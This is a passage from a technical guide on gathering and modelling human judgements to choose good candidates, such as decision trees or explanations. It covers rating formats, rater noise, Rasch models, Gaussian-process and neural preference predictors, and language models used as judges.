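The models also imply that the lists held about four results. Ranking four summaries therefore yields a comparison every 11 seconds, while choosing between two yields one every 40 seconds. For photos, the figures are about 4 and 7 seconds.

Ou and colleagues recommend ranking with distances, or choosing between two when speed matters most. Their main evidence is the learned utility, the optimiser's own estimate of how much the participant likes the results. They state that ranking with distances had the highest learned utility in both tasks, but their table of results supports this only for photos. For photos, choosing between two scored 0.170 lower than ranking with distances, and the rankings without distances scored about 0.06 lower. For summaries, choosing between two scored 0.229 higher than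 ranking with distances, and the three ranking formats did not differ significantly.

Even the photo result is hard to interpret, because the formats used different optimisers. Ratings went to a standard optimiser, choices to one designed for pairs, and rankings to an adapted version of the pairwise optimiser. A difference between formats may therefore come from the optimiser rather than from the question. The comparison among the three ranking formats is fairer, since they shared an optimiser. That optimiser learned only from the order of the results, so distances could help only by changing how people ranked.

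Participants' own reports were also inconclusive. They were not significantly more satisfied after ranking with distances than after choosing between two in either task, though in the photo task they rated their feedback 14 points clearer on a 100-point scale. The study gives the club a good reason to avoid single ratings during a search, but only a weak reason to prefer ranking with distances. Since reading a tree takes much longer than looking at a photo, a member who has already read four trees may as well rank them.

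### "Equal" and "I don't know"

A member who answers "equal" has understood both trees and found them about equally easy, which is evidence that their scores are close. "I don't know" is no evidence about the scores, though it may show that the trees are hard to judge. If the form offers neither option, a member who would have chosen one of them has to pick a tree, and the predictor learns from a preference the member doesn't have.

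People also use "I don't know" as a substitute for a tie. In Ou and colleagues' summary task, participants who could not record a tie ticked "I don't know" about six times as often as those who could. A slider has a similar problem, because its midpoint can mean either a tie or "I don't know". Ou and colleagues recommend offering both options explicitly.

The predictor should then use these answers. The optimisers in that study discarded both kinds, so participants' effort in recording ties was wasted. Zhao and colleagues instead fitted an extension of the Bradley-Terry model, which turns comparisons into scores. The extension gives ties their own probability, so a tie moves the two scores closer together.

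### Another answer or another candidate?

Two members rarely take the same time over a tree, and one member rarely takes the same time twice. If these errors are independent, averaging k answers gives:

standard error = σ / √k

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single answer. Four answers halve the error, and 16 halve it again. In Lage and colleagues' Mechanical Turk pilot, a standard error of 3.0 seconds from 33 people implies a σ of about 17 seconds, which is large if trees differ by only a few seconds.

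Every repeated answer uses up one that the club could have spent on a new tree. Suppose the club has 100 answers, divides them equally among some trees, and picks the tree with the best average. If the trees' true times have a standard deviation of s, the chosen tree will on average beat a typical one by:

expected gain = s² / √(s² + σ²/k) × m

The factor m is how far the best of the judged trees is expected to lie above the average, in standard deviations, and it grows with their number. It is 1.54 for 10 trees and 2.51 for 100, assuming normal distributions. With s = 5 seconds, the gains are:

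| Answers per tree | Trees judged | Gain if σ = 2.5 seconds | Gain if σ = 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 11.2 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 50 | 10.6 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 5.8 | 5.3 |

The club should ask about as many trees as possible when answers are precise, but when they are noisy, five answers on each of 20 trees are better than one answer on each of 100. With this budget, a second answer per tree becomes worthwhile once σ exceeds about 0.8 × s. Using a predictor makes new trees more worthwhile again, because an answer about a similar tree provides some of the information that a repeated answer would.

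The formula for the standard error assumes independent errors, and answers from the same person are not independent. If J members answer q questions each about a tree, and members' general speeds have a standard deviation of σ_J, then:

standard error = √(σ_J² / J + σ² / (J × q))

Suppose σ_J is 6 seconds and σ is 10 seconds. Ten answers from one member then give a standard error of 6.8 seconds, while one answer from each of ten members gives 3.7 seconds. Asking the same member more questions would never bring the standard error below 6 seconds. The first term largely cancels if the same members judge every tree, as they did in Lage and colleagues' search.

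Other purposes can require far more repetition. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, on a fixed budget of ratings, comparisons between two AI models could be more reproducible with as many as 100 ratings per item than with fewer ratings on more items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for the same raters judging many items, which raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. Both studies aimed to detect a difference between two models reliably, whereas the club only wants to find a good tree and can accept some risk of picking the second best.

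### Whom to ask

The tree's intended users are the natural judges, because even many answers from people with different needs can't replace theirs. But the intended users may be few or busy.

Crowd workers are cheap and plentiful. In Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues' *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), workers on Mechanical Turk marked which of 15 images showed a named thing. They earned 5 cents for about 15 seconds' work, or $12 an hour. All had at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%, yet they were wrong about 23% of the time.

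Experts can be more consistent. *Beyond Top Activations* reports an agreement of 0.395 among the workers in a validation test, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three of the researchers labelled samples from the same test and reached 0.774. Some of that difference may come from the researchers' shared understanding of the question, which outside experts might not have.

Crowd workers may also favour simple explanations over ones that need specialist knowledge. One image-recognition unit in the study responded to Alpine ibex. A worker who can't tell an ibex from other goats may reject a correct description, and asking more workers like that will repeat the mistake.

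Some answers will be unusable, whoever the judges are. Ou and colleagues collected data from 635 people and kept 360, after excluding those who answered implausibly fast, gave inconsistent personal details or failed other checks. The club should set such rules before it looks at the results, so that it can't exclude people because of which trees they prefer. If it wants to use crowd workers instead of members, it can first ask both groups about the same ten trees and check whether they rank them similarly.

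### When judges use a scale differently

Suppose one member rates three trees 2, 3 and 4, and another rates the same trees 3, 4 and 5. Subtracting each member's average and dividing by that member's standard deviation turns both sets into −1, 0 and 1. This correction works when the members have judged the same trees or a random selection. If the second member received better trees, the correction would erase a real difference in quality.

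The many-facet Rasch model handles incomplete data better, provided enough judges have candidates in common. It estimates the quality of the candidates and the severity of the judges at the same time. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formula:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − λ − τ_k

P_k is the probability that the judge gives score k, θ is the quality of the candidate, δ is the difficulty of the question, λ is the judge's severity, and τ_k is the threshold between scores k − 1 and k. If every tree gets the same single question, δ can be set to zero.

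For example, a tree might have a quality of 1, with a threshold of 0.5 between scores 3 and 4. For a lenient member with a severity of −0.5, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so 73% of this member's scores of 3 or 4 will be 4s. For a strict member with a severity of 1, the right-hand side is 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the share falls to 38%. *Rating the Raters* (2026) points out that all the quantities lie on one scale, so they can be compared directly. The strict member's extra 1.5 points of severity lower the score as much as a drop of 1.5 in the tree's quality would.

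This model can also help to diagnose disagreement. *VetScore* (2026) fitted a version with separate thresholds for each annotator, after annotators often disagreed about how much harm individual claims in answers to veterinary questions could do. The results suggested that the annotators were using the scale in systematically different ways rather than scoring inconsistently. A correction can remove systematic differences, whereas inconsistent scoring calls for more answers. The basic model assumes that each annotator's severity stays constant, which may not hold in a long study.

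*Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used judges' written reasons instead. Eight crowd workers read an AI system's answers to questions about news articles, rated each answer on a four-point scale from "complete" to "missing all", and explained each rating. GPT-4 then turned each rating and explanation into a score from 0 to 100, using a scoring guide that deducted, for example, 5 to 30 points for missing minor details and at least 40 for missing a major one.

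Three experts applied the same guide to 145 of the judgements. GPT-4's scores were closer to theirs than the raw ratings were, and agreement between the workers did not fall. "Missing major" averaged 50.9 points, while a simple conversion would have given it 30. The method lets researchers write the guide after seeing what judges mention, but it requires every judge to write an explanation, which GPT-4 may misread.

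### A worked case: judging explanations of neurons

*Beyond Top Activations* combines several of these ideas. The candidates are short explanations of neurons, the small units that make up a neural network. For each image, a neuron produces a number called its activation, and an automated method uses these numbers to propose an explanation, such as "dog".

Earlier studies showed people the images that activated a neuron most and asked whether the explanation fitted. This can miss serious errors, because a neuron whose top images are all dogs might not respond to most other images of dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues instead wanted to measure the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept across 50,000 images. With three raters per image at $0.004 an answer, this would cost $600 for one explanation.

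Choosing images at random would be cheaper, but most concepts are rare. If one image in a thousand shows the concept, a random sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of containing none. The researchers used a cheap AI model called SigLIP, which estimates how well an image matches a phrase, to choose more informative images:

1. SigLIP estimates the presence of the concept in every image.
2. For each image, the program measures how far the activation and SigLIP's estimate lie from their averages, in standard deviations, and multiplies the two.
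3. It draws images with a probability proportional to the size of that product, ignoring its sign. Images that should affect the correlation most appear most often.
4. It mixes in uniform random sampling, with a weight of 20%, in case SigLIP has missed something.
5. After people have labelled the images, it multiplies each image's contribution by p/q, where p is the probability of drawing the image uniformly and q is the probability actually used.

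The last step prevents the sample from distorting the estimate. An image sampled at 50 times its uniform probability counts for one fiftieth. The fourth step also limits each image's weight to at most five, because it keeps q at or above 0.2 × p.

The researchers report that this method needs about 13 times fewer images for the same accuracy. The reduction depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. In a simulation with 180 images, the average error in the correlation fell from 67.7% to 8.9% when SigLIP's recognition was almost perfect. The error barely changed when SigLIP was close to guessing, at 26.8% compared with 27.1%.

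The second problem was errors by the raters. If 10 images in 1,000 show a dog and a rater is wrong 23% of the time, the rater will mark about 8 real dogs and 228 images without one. Majority voting treats two "yes" answers out of three as a definite yes. Oikarinen and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the concept is present:

1. Start with a prior, the probability before anyone answers. One version uses 5% for every image.
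2. Calculate how likely the answers are if the concept is present. For two "yes" answers and one "no", this is 0.77 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.136.
3. Calculate how likely they are if it is absent: 0.23 × 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.041.
4. Weight each by its prior and take the share that belongs to "present": (0.05 × 0.136) / (0.05 × 0.136 + 0.95 × 0.041) = 0.15.

Two votes out of three give only a 15% chance that the dog is there, because dogs are rare and mistakes are common. Three votes out of three raise it to 66%. Another version takes the prior for each image from SigLIP. If that prior is 60%, two votes out of three raise the probability to 83%.

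The researchers report that this aggregation cuts the number of ratings needed about threefold, and that the two methods together cut costs about 40-fold. An earlier version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), reported savings of 30-fold from sampling and fivefold from aggregation. It measured an error rate of 13% on five neurons with clear concepts, whereas the final version tested ten neurons and used 23%. Such savings depend heavily on the test conditions, so another team should run its own pilot before setting a budget.

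The main study covered 1,000 pairs of neurons and explanations, with 180 images and three raters each, and cost $2,160. The researchers chose three raters by plotting expected error against cost, and found that larger budgets justified more raters per image. How much to rely on SigLIP also depended on the budget. Below about 100 human answers per neuron, SigLIP alone did as well as SigLIP combined with human answers. The combination was best between 100 and 1,000 answers, and human answers with the 5% prior were best above that.

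The SigLIP prior may have favoured the winning method, Linear Explanations, because that method learns its explanations from SigLIP's labels. With this prior, Linear Explanations beat CLIP-Dissect by a statistically significant margin on both networks in the study. With the 5% prior, it still scored higher, but the difference was not significant on either network.

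## Predicting judgements from similar candidates

A predictor can work only if people judge similar candidates similarly, so the mushroom club has to decide what counts as similar before any formula can help.

### Describing the candidates

The two early experiments described each candidate by a list of numbers. Lage and colleagues used feature importance for their trees, and Virgolin and colleagues used six counts for their formulas. The club might describe a tree by its number of nodes, the length of its longest path and the share of its questions that concern smell. Each tree is then a point in three-dimensional space, and the distance between two points shows how much the trees differ.

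Two trees may differ by 50 nodes but never by more than 1 in their share of smell questions, so node count would dominate the unscaled distance. Rescaling each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the collection prevents this.

A common way to turn distance into similarity is the squared-exponential formula:

similarity = exp(−distance² / (2 × length scale²))

Trees with identical descriptions have a similarity of 1, and similarity falls towards 0 as the distance between descriptions grows. The length scale sets how fast it falls. It is roughly how far apart two trees' descriptions must be before their judgements can differ much.

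If the list omits something people care about, more answers won't fix the predictions. Suppose members rate trees that open with a question about smell at 70 on average and trees that open with spore colour at 40, but the list doesn't record the opening question. If the club judges equal numbers of both, the predictor will give otherwise identical trees of either kind about 55, which is 15 points too low for those that open with smell and 15 too high for those that open with spore colour. If all the judged trees open with smell, the predictor will also give about 70 to trees that open with spore colour, and the optimiser may choose one of those.

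Listing every feature that might matter can also hurt the predictions. With a length scale of 1, two trees that differ by 0.5 on one feature have a similarity of 0.88. If they also differ by 0.5 on nine features that nobody cares about, their similarity drops to 0.29, and the predictor can learn little about one from an answer about the other. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, give each feature its own weight in the distance and learn the weights from the answers. A feature with a weight near zero has almost no effect on the similarity. But a hundred answers are too few to estimate dozens of weights well.

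Prompts, chatbot responses and written explanations have no obvious counts to list, so researchers usually describe them with an embedding, a long list of numbers that a neural network produces for a text or picture. Items with similar content tend to get similar numbers. Chen and Tong (2026) search among scientific hypotheses this way in *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Machine Learning Predictions*.

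Similar content does not guarantee similar judgements, though. Two explanations can share nearly all their words while one is clear and the other has a confusing double negative. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of predictors for chatbot responses, found that methods with fixed embeddings worked much better when the embeddings came from a language model already trained on about 26 million preference comparisons than when they came from a general-purpose one. Most projects have fewer comparisons than that, but they can often use embeddings from a model that another project has trained this way.

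When only a few judgements are available, each candidate needs a short description. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that helps a user steer an image generator towards a picture the user has in mind, typically with 50 questions. Pixels would have far too many dimensions for that, so the system describes each picture by the settings of a small family of transformations inside the generator. This limits the search to pictures that those transformations can produce.

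### From one rating to every tree

Gaussian process regression uses the similarities between trees to predict their scores. It is also called kriging, a name that the textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* traces to geostatistics. Before anyone has judged a tree, the method assumes that each score follows a normal distribution and that the scores of similar trees tend to be high or low together.

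Suppose a club's members rate trees from 0 to 100. The club expects the true scores to have a mean of 50 and a variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10). Each rating also contains noise with a variance of 25 (a standard deviation of 5). The members rate one tree at 70, and the club wants to predict the score of another tree whose similarity to the first is k.

A natural prediction moves some fraction w of the way from the prior mean towards the rating:

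prediction = 50 + w × (70 − 50)

The best w makes the expected squared error as small as possible. Three quantities determine that error. The new tree's score has a variance of 100. The rating has a variance of 100 + 25 = 125, because it contains both the judged tree's true score and the noise. The two have a covariance of 100k, which measures how far they move together. The expected squared error is therefore:

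100 − 2w × 100k + w² × 125

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = 100k / 125. Putting this back into the expression gives the variance that remains after the rating:

remaining variance = 100 − (100k)² / 125

With normal distributions, no other way of using the rating gives a smaller expected error. If the length scale is 1, the results are:

| Distance from the judged tree | Similarity | Prediction | Standard deviation |
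|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 66.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 64.1 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 59.7 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 52.2 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 50.2 | 10.0 |

Even the judged tree gets a prediction of 66 rather than 70, because some of its lead over the average is probably noise. For a tree at distance 0.5, the predictor interpolates, and the rating raises the prediction and reduces its uncertainty. At distance 3 the predictor extrapolates and falls back on the club's initial assumption of a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. These standard deviations are for the tree's true score. To predict the next rating of the tree at distance 0.5, the club would have to add the noise again, which gives a standard deviation of √(37.7 + 25), or about 7.9.

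With several judged trees, the weights come from a system of equations that also takes account of the similarities among the judged trees:

w = (C + N)⁻¹ c

Here c lists the covariance between each judged tree's score and the new tree's score, C is the table of covariances among the judged trees' scores, and N adds the noise variance to C's diagonal. The prediction is the prior mean plus the sum of each judged tree's weight times its score's difference from that mean.

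The equations give less weight to repeated information. Suppose the club collects two ratings and both are 70. If both are for the same tree, at distance 0.5 from the new one, the prediction is 65.7 with a standard deviation of 5.5. If they are for two trees on opposite sides of the new one, each at distance 0.5, the prediction is 69.0 with a standard deviation of 4.0.

### When the fallback fails

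Extrapolation looks safe in the table because the uncertainty returns to its starting value wherever the club has no data, but this safety depends on three conditions.

The length scale has to be about right. If the club sets it to 3 instead of 1, the tree at distance 3 gets a prediction of 59.7 with a standard deviation of 8.4, although the members have judged nothing near it. Rasmussen and Williams's textbook chapter *Regression* gives an example with data generated using a length scale of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a length scale of 3, the fitted curve is too smooth to follow the data, so the estimated noise rises to 0.89. With a length scale of 0.3, the estimated noise falls almost to zero and the uncertainty grows rapidly away from the data points. People usually choose the setting that makes the observed ratings most probable. In the textbook's example this method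 clearly favours the true setting, but several settings may fit a few noisy human ratings about equally well.

Someone also has to check whether the ratings fit the model, because the standard deviation doesn't show whether they do. *Regression* points out that the variance depends on which candidates people judged, not on the ratings they gave. If the two trees on opposite sides had received 90 and 30 instead of 70 and 70, the prediction would fall to 59.5, but its standard deviation would still be 4.0. A person would conclude from such different ratings that something important changes between the two trees, but the predictor accounts for that change only if the club estimates the length scale and noise again.

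Finally, the distance has to reflect the differences that affect people's judgements. Suppose the club describes trees by node count alone and has judged a nine-node tree built on smell and colour. A nine-node tree built on entirely different features is at distance 0, so the predictor treats it as the same tree and predicts 66 with a standard deviation of 4.5, even though the members would see it as an extrapolation.

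### Turning comparisons into scores

Comparisons need one more step, because a choice between two trees isn't a score. Both standard models give every candidate a hidden score, s, and turn the gap between two scores into a probability. The Bradley-Terry model uses:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

The probit model starts from a story about the judge. Each time a judge looks at a tree, the impression it makes is the hidden score plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and the judge picks the tree with the better impression. The difference between two such impressions has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so:

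P(A preferred to B) = Φ((s_A − s_B) / (√2 × σ))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ = 1, the models give:

| Score gap | Bradley-Terry | Probit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 76% |
| 2 | 88% | 92% |
| 3 | 95% | 98% |

The choice between probit and Bradley-Terry matters mainly for upsets. If both models give the stronger tree a 73% chance of winning at a gap of 1, then at a gap of 5 the weaker tree wins about once in 1,000 comparisons under probit and about once in 150 under Bradley-Terry. A careless click against a strong favourite therefore shifts the scores more under probit.

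To fit the scores, a program searches for the values that make the observed choices most probable. If members preferred A to B in three comparisons out of four, the best Bradley-Terry gap is ln 3, or about 1.1, which predicts a 75% chance of preferring A. If they preferred A all four times, the best gap is infinite, which four answers are too few to justify. So the program also needs a prior, which a Gaussian process can provide.

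Chu and Ghahramani combine the two by choosing the scores that minimise the sum of two penalties. One is large when the scores make the observed choices improbable, and the other when the scores are improbable under the Gaussian process, for instance when two very similar trees have very different scores. They prove that the problem is convex, so a program can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach with the Bradley-Terry formula.

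The second penalty shrinks the fitted gap more when the trees are similar, as the example of four wins out of four shows. Suppose each score has a prior variance of 1. If the trees are unrelated, the fitted gap is about 1.5, which gives A a predicted 81% chance of winning the next comparison. If their similarity is 0.88, the gap is only about 0.4 and the predicted chance is 59%, because a large difference between nearly identical trees is improbable under the prior. If members really do see a large difference, establishing it will take more answers or a better description of the trees.

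As with ratings, the model then predicts scores for unjudged trees from their similarity to judged ones. Uncertainty in these scores also affects the predicted choice between two trees. With σ = 1 and a score gap known to be exactly 1, the probit model gives a probability of 76%. If the gap is instead predicted to be 1 with a variance of 4, Chu and Ghahramani's formula adds that variance to the noise variance of 2, and the probability falls to Φ(1/√6), or 66%. For trees unlike any already judged, the predicted gap shrinks and its variance grows, so the probability moves towards 50%.

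Comparisons identify only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves those differences, and therefore every probability, unchanged, so the club still needs a few ratings to anchor the scale. If members compare smell trees with each other and colour trees with each other but never a smell tree with a colour tree, their answers give no information about the difference between the two groups, and any estimate of it comes from the prior alone.

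A single hidden score also forces people's preferences into one consistent order. If members prefer A to B, B to C and C to A equally often, the best fit gives all three trees the same score, although nobody thinks they are equal. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) covers models with several conflicting scores and models where people can't tell close candidates apart.

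Kayal and colleagues prove that comparisons and ratings require the same order of answers to find a nearly optimal candidate, although comparisons may seem to contain much less information. This result ignores constant factors, so comparisons could still require several times as many answers. The proof assumes that the researcher knows a suitable measure of similarity in advance.

### Neural predictors

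A Gaussian process becomes slow with many answers because its calculation time grows with the cube of the number of answers. Ten times as many answers take about 1,000 times as long. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) compared a Gaussian process with a neural network on a standard mathematical test problem, using computed preferences instead of human ones. With 10 dimensions, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the neural network completed all 4,000. The club, with a hundred or so answers, would not reach this limit.

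Neural networks also handle complicated relationships better, which is why developers use them as reward models for chatbots. The network turns a prompt and a response into an embedding, and a small final part, the head, turns the embedding into a hidden score. Training usually uses the Bradley-Terry formula. But these predictors need a lot of data. When Cercola and colleagues trained a small one on 1,400 comparisons, with an AI judge in place of people, its best version correctly predicted 60% of new choices, compared with 50% for guessing.

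The greater danger for a search is a model that makes confident predictions far from its data. Suppose members have compared trees of 5 to 15 nodes and tended to prefer the larger ones because they are more informative, with each extra node adding 0.5 to the hidden score. A network that extends this trend linearly scores a 60-node tree 22.5 points above a 15-node tree. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap gives a near-certain prediction that members would prefer the 60-node tree, although they might find it unreadable. A Gaussian process with a sensible length scale would predict a probability close to 50%.

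A single network gives scores without a measure of their uncertainty. A predicted probability of 50% can mean that people are evenly split over two trees or that the training data included nothing like them. More answers would help only in the second case.

Researchers can try to separate the two cases with an ensemble. They train several networks from different random starting values, often on different subsets of the answers, and measure how much the predictions vary. If five networks all predict 50%, people are probably split. If some predict 90% and others 10%, the data don't determine the prediction.

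Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement of this kind reveals errors. They first trained a model on a full set of human comparisons between summaries and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with answers drawn from those probabilities, so that they could measure every error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that disagreement ranked the errors perfectly. Larger ensembles and larger networks helped only modestly. Yet the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated; when it predicted 70%, it was right about 70% of the time. A predictor can therefore be well calibrated and still give little indication of which candidates it gets wrong.

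Gleave and Irving suspect that the networks were too alike because they had all started from the same pretrained language model. If this model wrongly represents two explanations as nearly identical, all the networks in the ensemble share the mistake, so their predictions agree. The networks in later ensembles often have even more in common, because training separate models takes a lot of compute. For example, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes 10 reward models with separate heads on one shared, partly trained foundation.

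Networks in an ensemble trained on comparisons can also give the same candidate different scores while predicting the same preferences. One network might score two trees 1 and 0, and another might score them 11 and 10, but both predict a 73% preference for the first tree. *RewardUQ* prevents this with a penalty that pulls every network's scores towards zero. Measuring disagreement about the gap between the two trees' scores would also avoid the problem.

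Dropout, which Virgolin and colleagues used for their formulas, takes less compute because it needs only one trained network. It measures uncertainty as the spread of the network's scores when different units are switched off. But these scores all come from one set of learned connections, so they vary less freely than those of separately trained networks.

The size of the spread is also partly arbitrary. Suppose the score is a sum of contributions from the last layer of units. The program switches off each unit with probability p and scales up the others to compensate. The variance of the score is then:

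p / (1 − p) × the sum of the squared contributions

Raising p from a quarter to a half makes the spread 1.7 times as large for the same network. The formula doesn't include the number of answers or the distance to the nearest judged candidate. Both can affect the contributions, but the spread won't necessarily grow for candidates further from the predictor's data.

Another option is to keep the embedding fixed and calculate only the head's uncertainty. Cercola and colleagues did this for a head with about 512 parameters. The calculation is fast and has a clear statistical meaning, but it treats the embedding as correct, so the uncertainty does not increase when the embedding fails to represent a quality.

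*RewardUQ* compared two kinds of ensemble, dropout, and a method like Cercola's on large sets of preference comparisons. Estimating the uncertainty of the head alone did best in most settings, but an ensemble of heads beat it on one of the three training sets. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. The comparison tested the uncertainty estimates on a fixed test set, not in a search, where the optimiser would favour candidates that the predictor overrates.

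*Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) proves an upper limit on a neural predictor's error after training on comparisons. The limit applies to the difference between two scores, because comparisons reveal only differences. It also requires an extremely wide network, whose width grows with the number of questions and candidates, so theory offers only limited reassurance.

For the club's trees, with a few sensible features and a hundred answers, a Gaussian process is the better choice. For chatbot responses or written explanations, a simple head on a pretrained embedding is a reasonable start, as long as the club treats the head's uncertainty estimates as rough.

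### How structure saves questions

Similarity can also reduce the number of questions. The club's 500 trees form 124,750 pairs (500 × 499 / 2). Members don't have to compare them all, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. Standard sorting methods use this to order the trees with about 4,500 comparisons (500 × log₂ 500). At 6 seconds each, the pace of the students who compared formulas, that would take about 7.5 hours.

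No method can do much better if any order is possible. Each answer at best halves the number of orders that remain, and it takes about 3,770 halvings to get from all possible orders of 500 trees down to one.

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, showed how many fewer comparisons are needed if preferences have a simple structure. They assume that every candidate is a point in d-dimensional space, that the judge's ideal candidate is also a point, and that the judge prefers whichever of two candidates is closer to the ideal. In the club's case, the ideal might be a tree with nine nodes and mostly smell questions, so both smaller and larger trees would be worse.

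If a member prefers tree A to tree B, the ideal must be on A's side of the line halfway between them. A few answers confine the ideal to a small region. Most of the remaining comparisons can then be predicted without asking, because one tree is closer than the other to every point in the region. The algorithm adds trees in random order and asks about a pair only if the line halfway between them crosses the region.

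The number of possible orders now grows only like n^(2d), where n is the number of candidates. For 500 trees, Jamieson and Nowak's formulas give these minimum numbers of questions:

| Assumption | Fewest questions that can settle the order |
|---|---|
| Any order is possible | about 3,770 |
| Ideal point in six dimensions | about 92 |
| Ideal point in two dimensions | about 33 |
| Ideal point in one dimension | about 17 |

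Jamieson and Nowak prove that their algorithm needs at most a constant times d × log n questions on average. In simulations with 100 candidates, it never needed more than twice the minimum. If the same held for the club, it would need at most about 66 questions in two dimensions and about 184 in six.

The reduction in questions comes from choosing each one based on earlier answers. In two dimensions, asking about a random half of all the pairs would determine the complete order with a probability of only about 25%. Random questions would work better for the club than this result suggests, because the club wants one good tree, not a complete order.

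The guarantee depends on strong assumptions: the club must know the position of every tree in advance, the distances must match its members' preferences exactly, and every answer must be correct. The bound is also an average that treats all possible orders as equally likely. In two or more dimensions, an unlucky arrangement of the trees can require n − 1 questions, or 499 for the club.

The method can tolerate some wrong answers. If different people answer independently, the algorithm can ask several of them each question and take the majority answer. The number of questions then grows with 1 / (1 − 2p)², where p is the chance of a wrong answer. This factor is 2.8 for an error rate of 20% and 25 for an error rate of 40%. Asking the same person again doesn't help if they make the same mistake every time. In this case, Jamieson and Nowak infer a doubtful comparison from the person's answers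 about other candidates, and they can guarantee only an approximately correct order.

They tried this version on human judgements of how similar 100 sounds were to each other. They used the judgements to place the sounds in a space, then ranked the sounds by similarity to each sound in turn. In two dimensions, the algorithm queried 14.5% of the pairs and put 31% of all pairs in the wrong order. In three dimensions, it queried 18.5% and put 29% in the wrong order.

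Asking about every pair would have removed at most about 8 of the 29 to 31 percentage points of error, as long as the predictor kept the same description of the sounds. This is because the positions, which the researchers calculated from the same human data, were inconsistent with 23% of the human comparisons in two dimensions and 21% in three. Some of those mismatches must come from inconsistent answers and some from qualities of the sounds that two or three dimensions can't represent.

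## Using AI models in place of missing judgements

The predictors described so far learn what people value mainly from the judgements that researchers collect. A pretrained language model has already learned some of this from the reviews, corrections, marked essays and complaints in its training text, so it can often tell a clear explanation from a muddled one before anyone in the mushroom club has judged either.

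Suppose the club wants a written explanation with each of the tree's predictions, such as "Poisonous, because it smells foul". If an AI model can already score explanations for clarity, accuracy and three other qualities, the members' judgements are needed only to set a weight for each quality. Eighty judgements then give 16 per weight. A predictor with a weight for each of the 1,000 numbers in an embedding would have one judgement for every 12 or so weights.

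The saving depends on the model judging clarity as the members do. The model's own preferences determine the answer to any question the members' judgements leave open.

### A filter trained on accept-or-reject answers

Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, asked crowd workers to judge explanations instead of writing them. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, generated explanations for answers to everyday multiple-choice questions and for decisions about whether one sentence follows from another. For each case, it produced one explanation by always choosing the most probable next word, and four more by choosing words with some randomness. Three workers accepted or rejected each explanation.

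All three workers accepted the first explanation for 46% of the questions and 32% of the sentence pairs. The random explanations were worse on average. But for about 80% of the questions and 51% of the sentence pairs, all three workers accepted at least one of the five explanations, so the remaining problem was to find it.

The researchers therefore trained a filter to predict whether workers would accept an explanation. The filter was a pretrained language model with 3 billion parameters. They collected about 19,000 answers per task, including those for testing. Another version of the filter learned from one answer per explanation instead of three, or about 5,000 answers. The table shows how often each method picked an explanation that all three workers accepted.

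| Method of choosing one of five | Questions | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| The one GPT-3 found most probable | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| Filter, one answer per explanation | 57.4% | 38.5% |
| Filter, three answers per explanation | 59.9% | 38.7% |
| Best possible choice | 82.0% | 52.4% |

The filter closed about a quarter of the gap between GPT-3's top choice and the best possible choice for the questions, and a third for the sentence pairs. Tripling the number of answers improved the results little. The filter also beat GPT-3's top choice when a new group of workers judged the sentence pairs, by 35.0% to 31.6%, so it had not merely learned the first group's preferences.

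The filter had partly learned to recognise good style, since a version given only the explanations, without the question, still picked an acceptable one 47% of the time. When the full filter chose a different explanation from GPT-3's first, its choice usually gave more new information and supported the answer better, but was less grammatical and, for the questions, less factual. A mushroom club could not accept less factual explanations, so it would need to ask its members about accuracy separately.

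### Criteria fitted to about 80 judgements

Five thousand answers are far more than the club can collect. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, reduced the number by having a language model propose the qualities that might matter and using the human judgements only to weight them. Their method has four steps:

1. **Generate.** From a description of the task and the judged examples, a language model produces 10 short criteria, five detailed scoring guides and two further AI judges tuned on the examples. For the club, one criterion might be "names a feature the reader can see or smell".
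2. **Retrieve.** A search program adds suitable measures from a bank of 48 existing ones and keeps the 30 candidates that best fit the task.
3. **Regress.** The program scores the judged examples on all 30, weights the measures by how well they track the human judgements, keeps the top five and calculates the weights again. It then drops any generated criterion with a negative weight.
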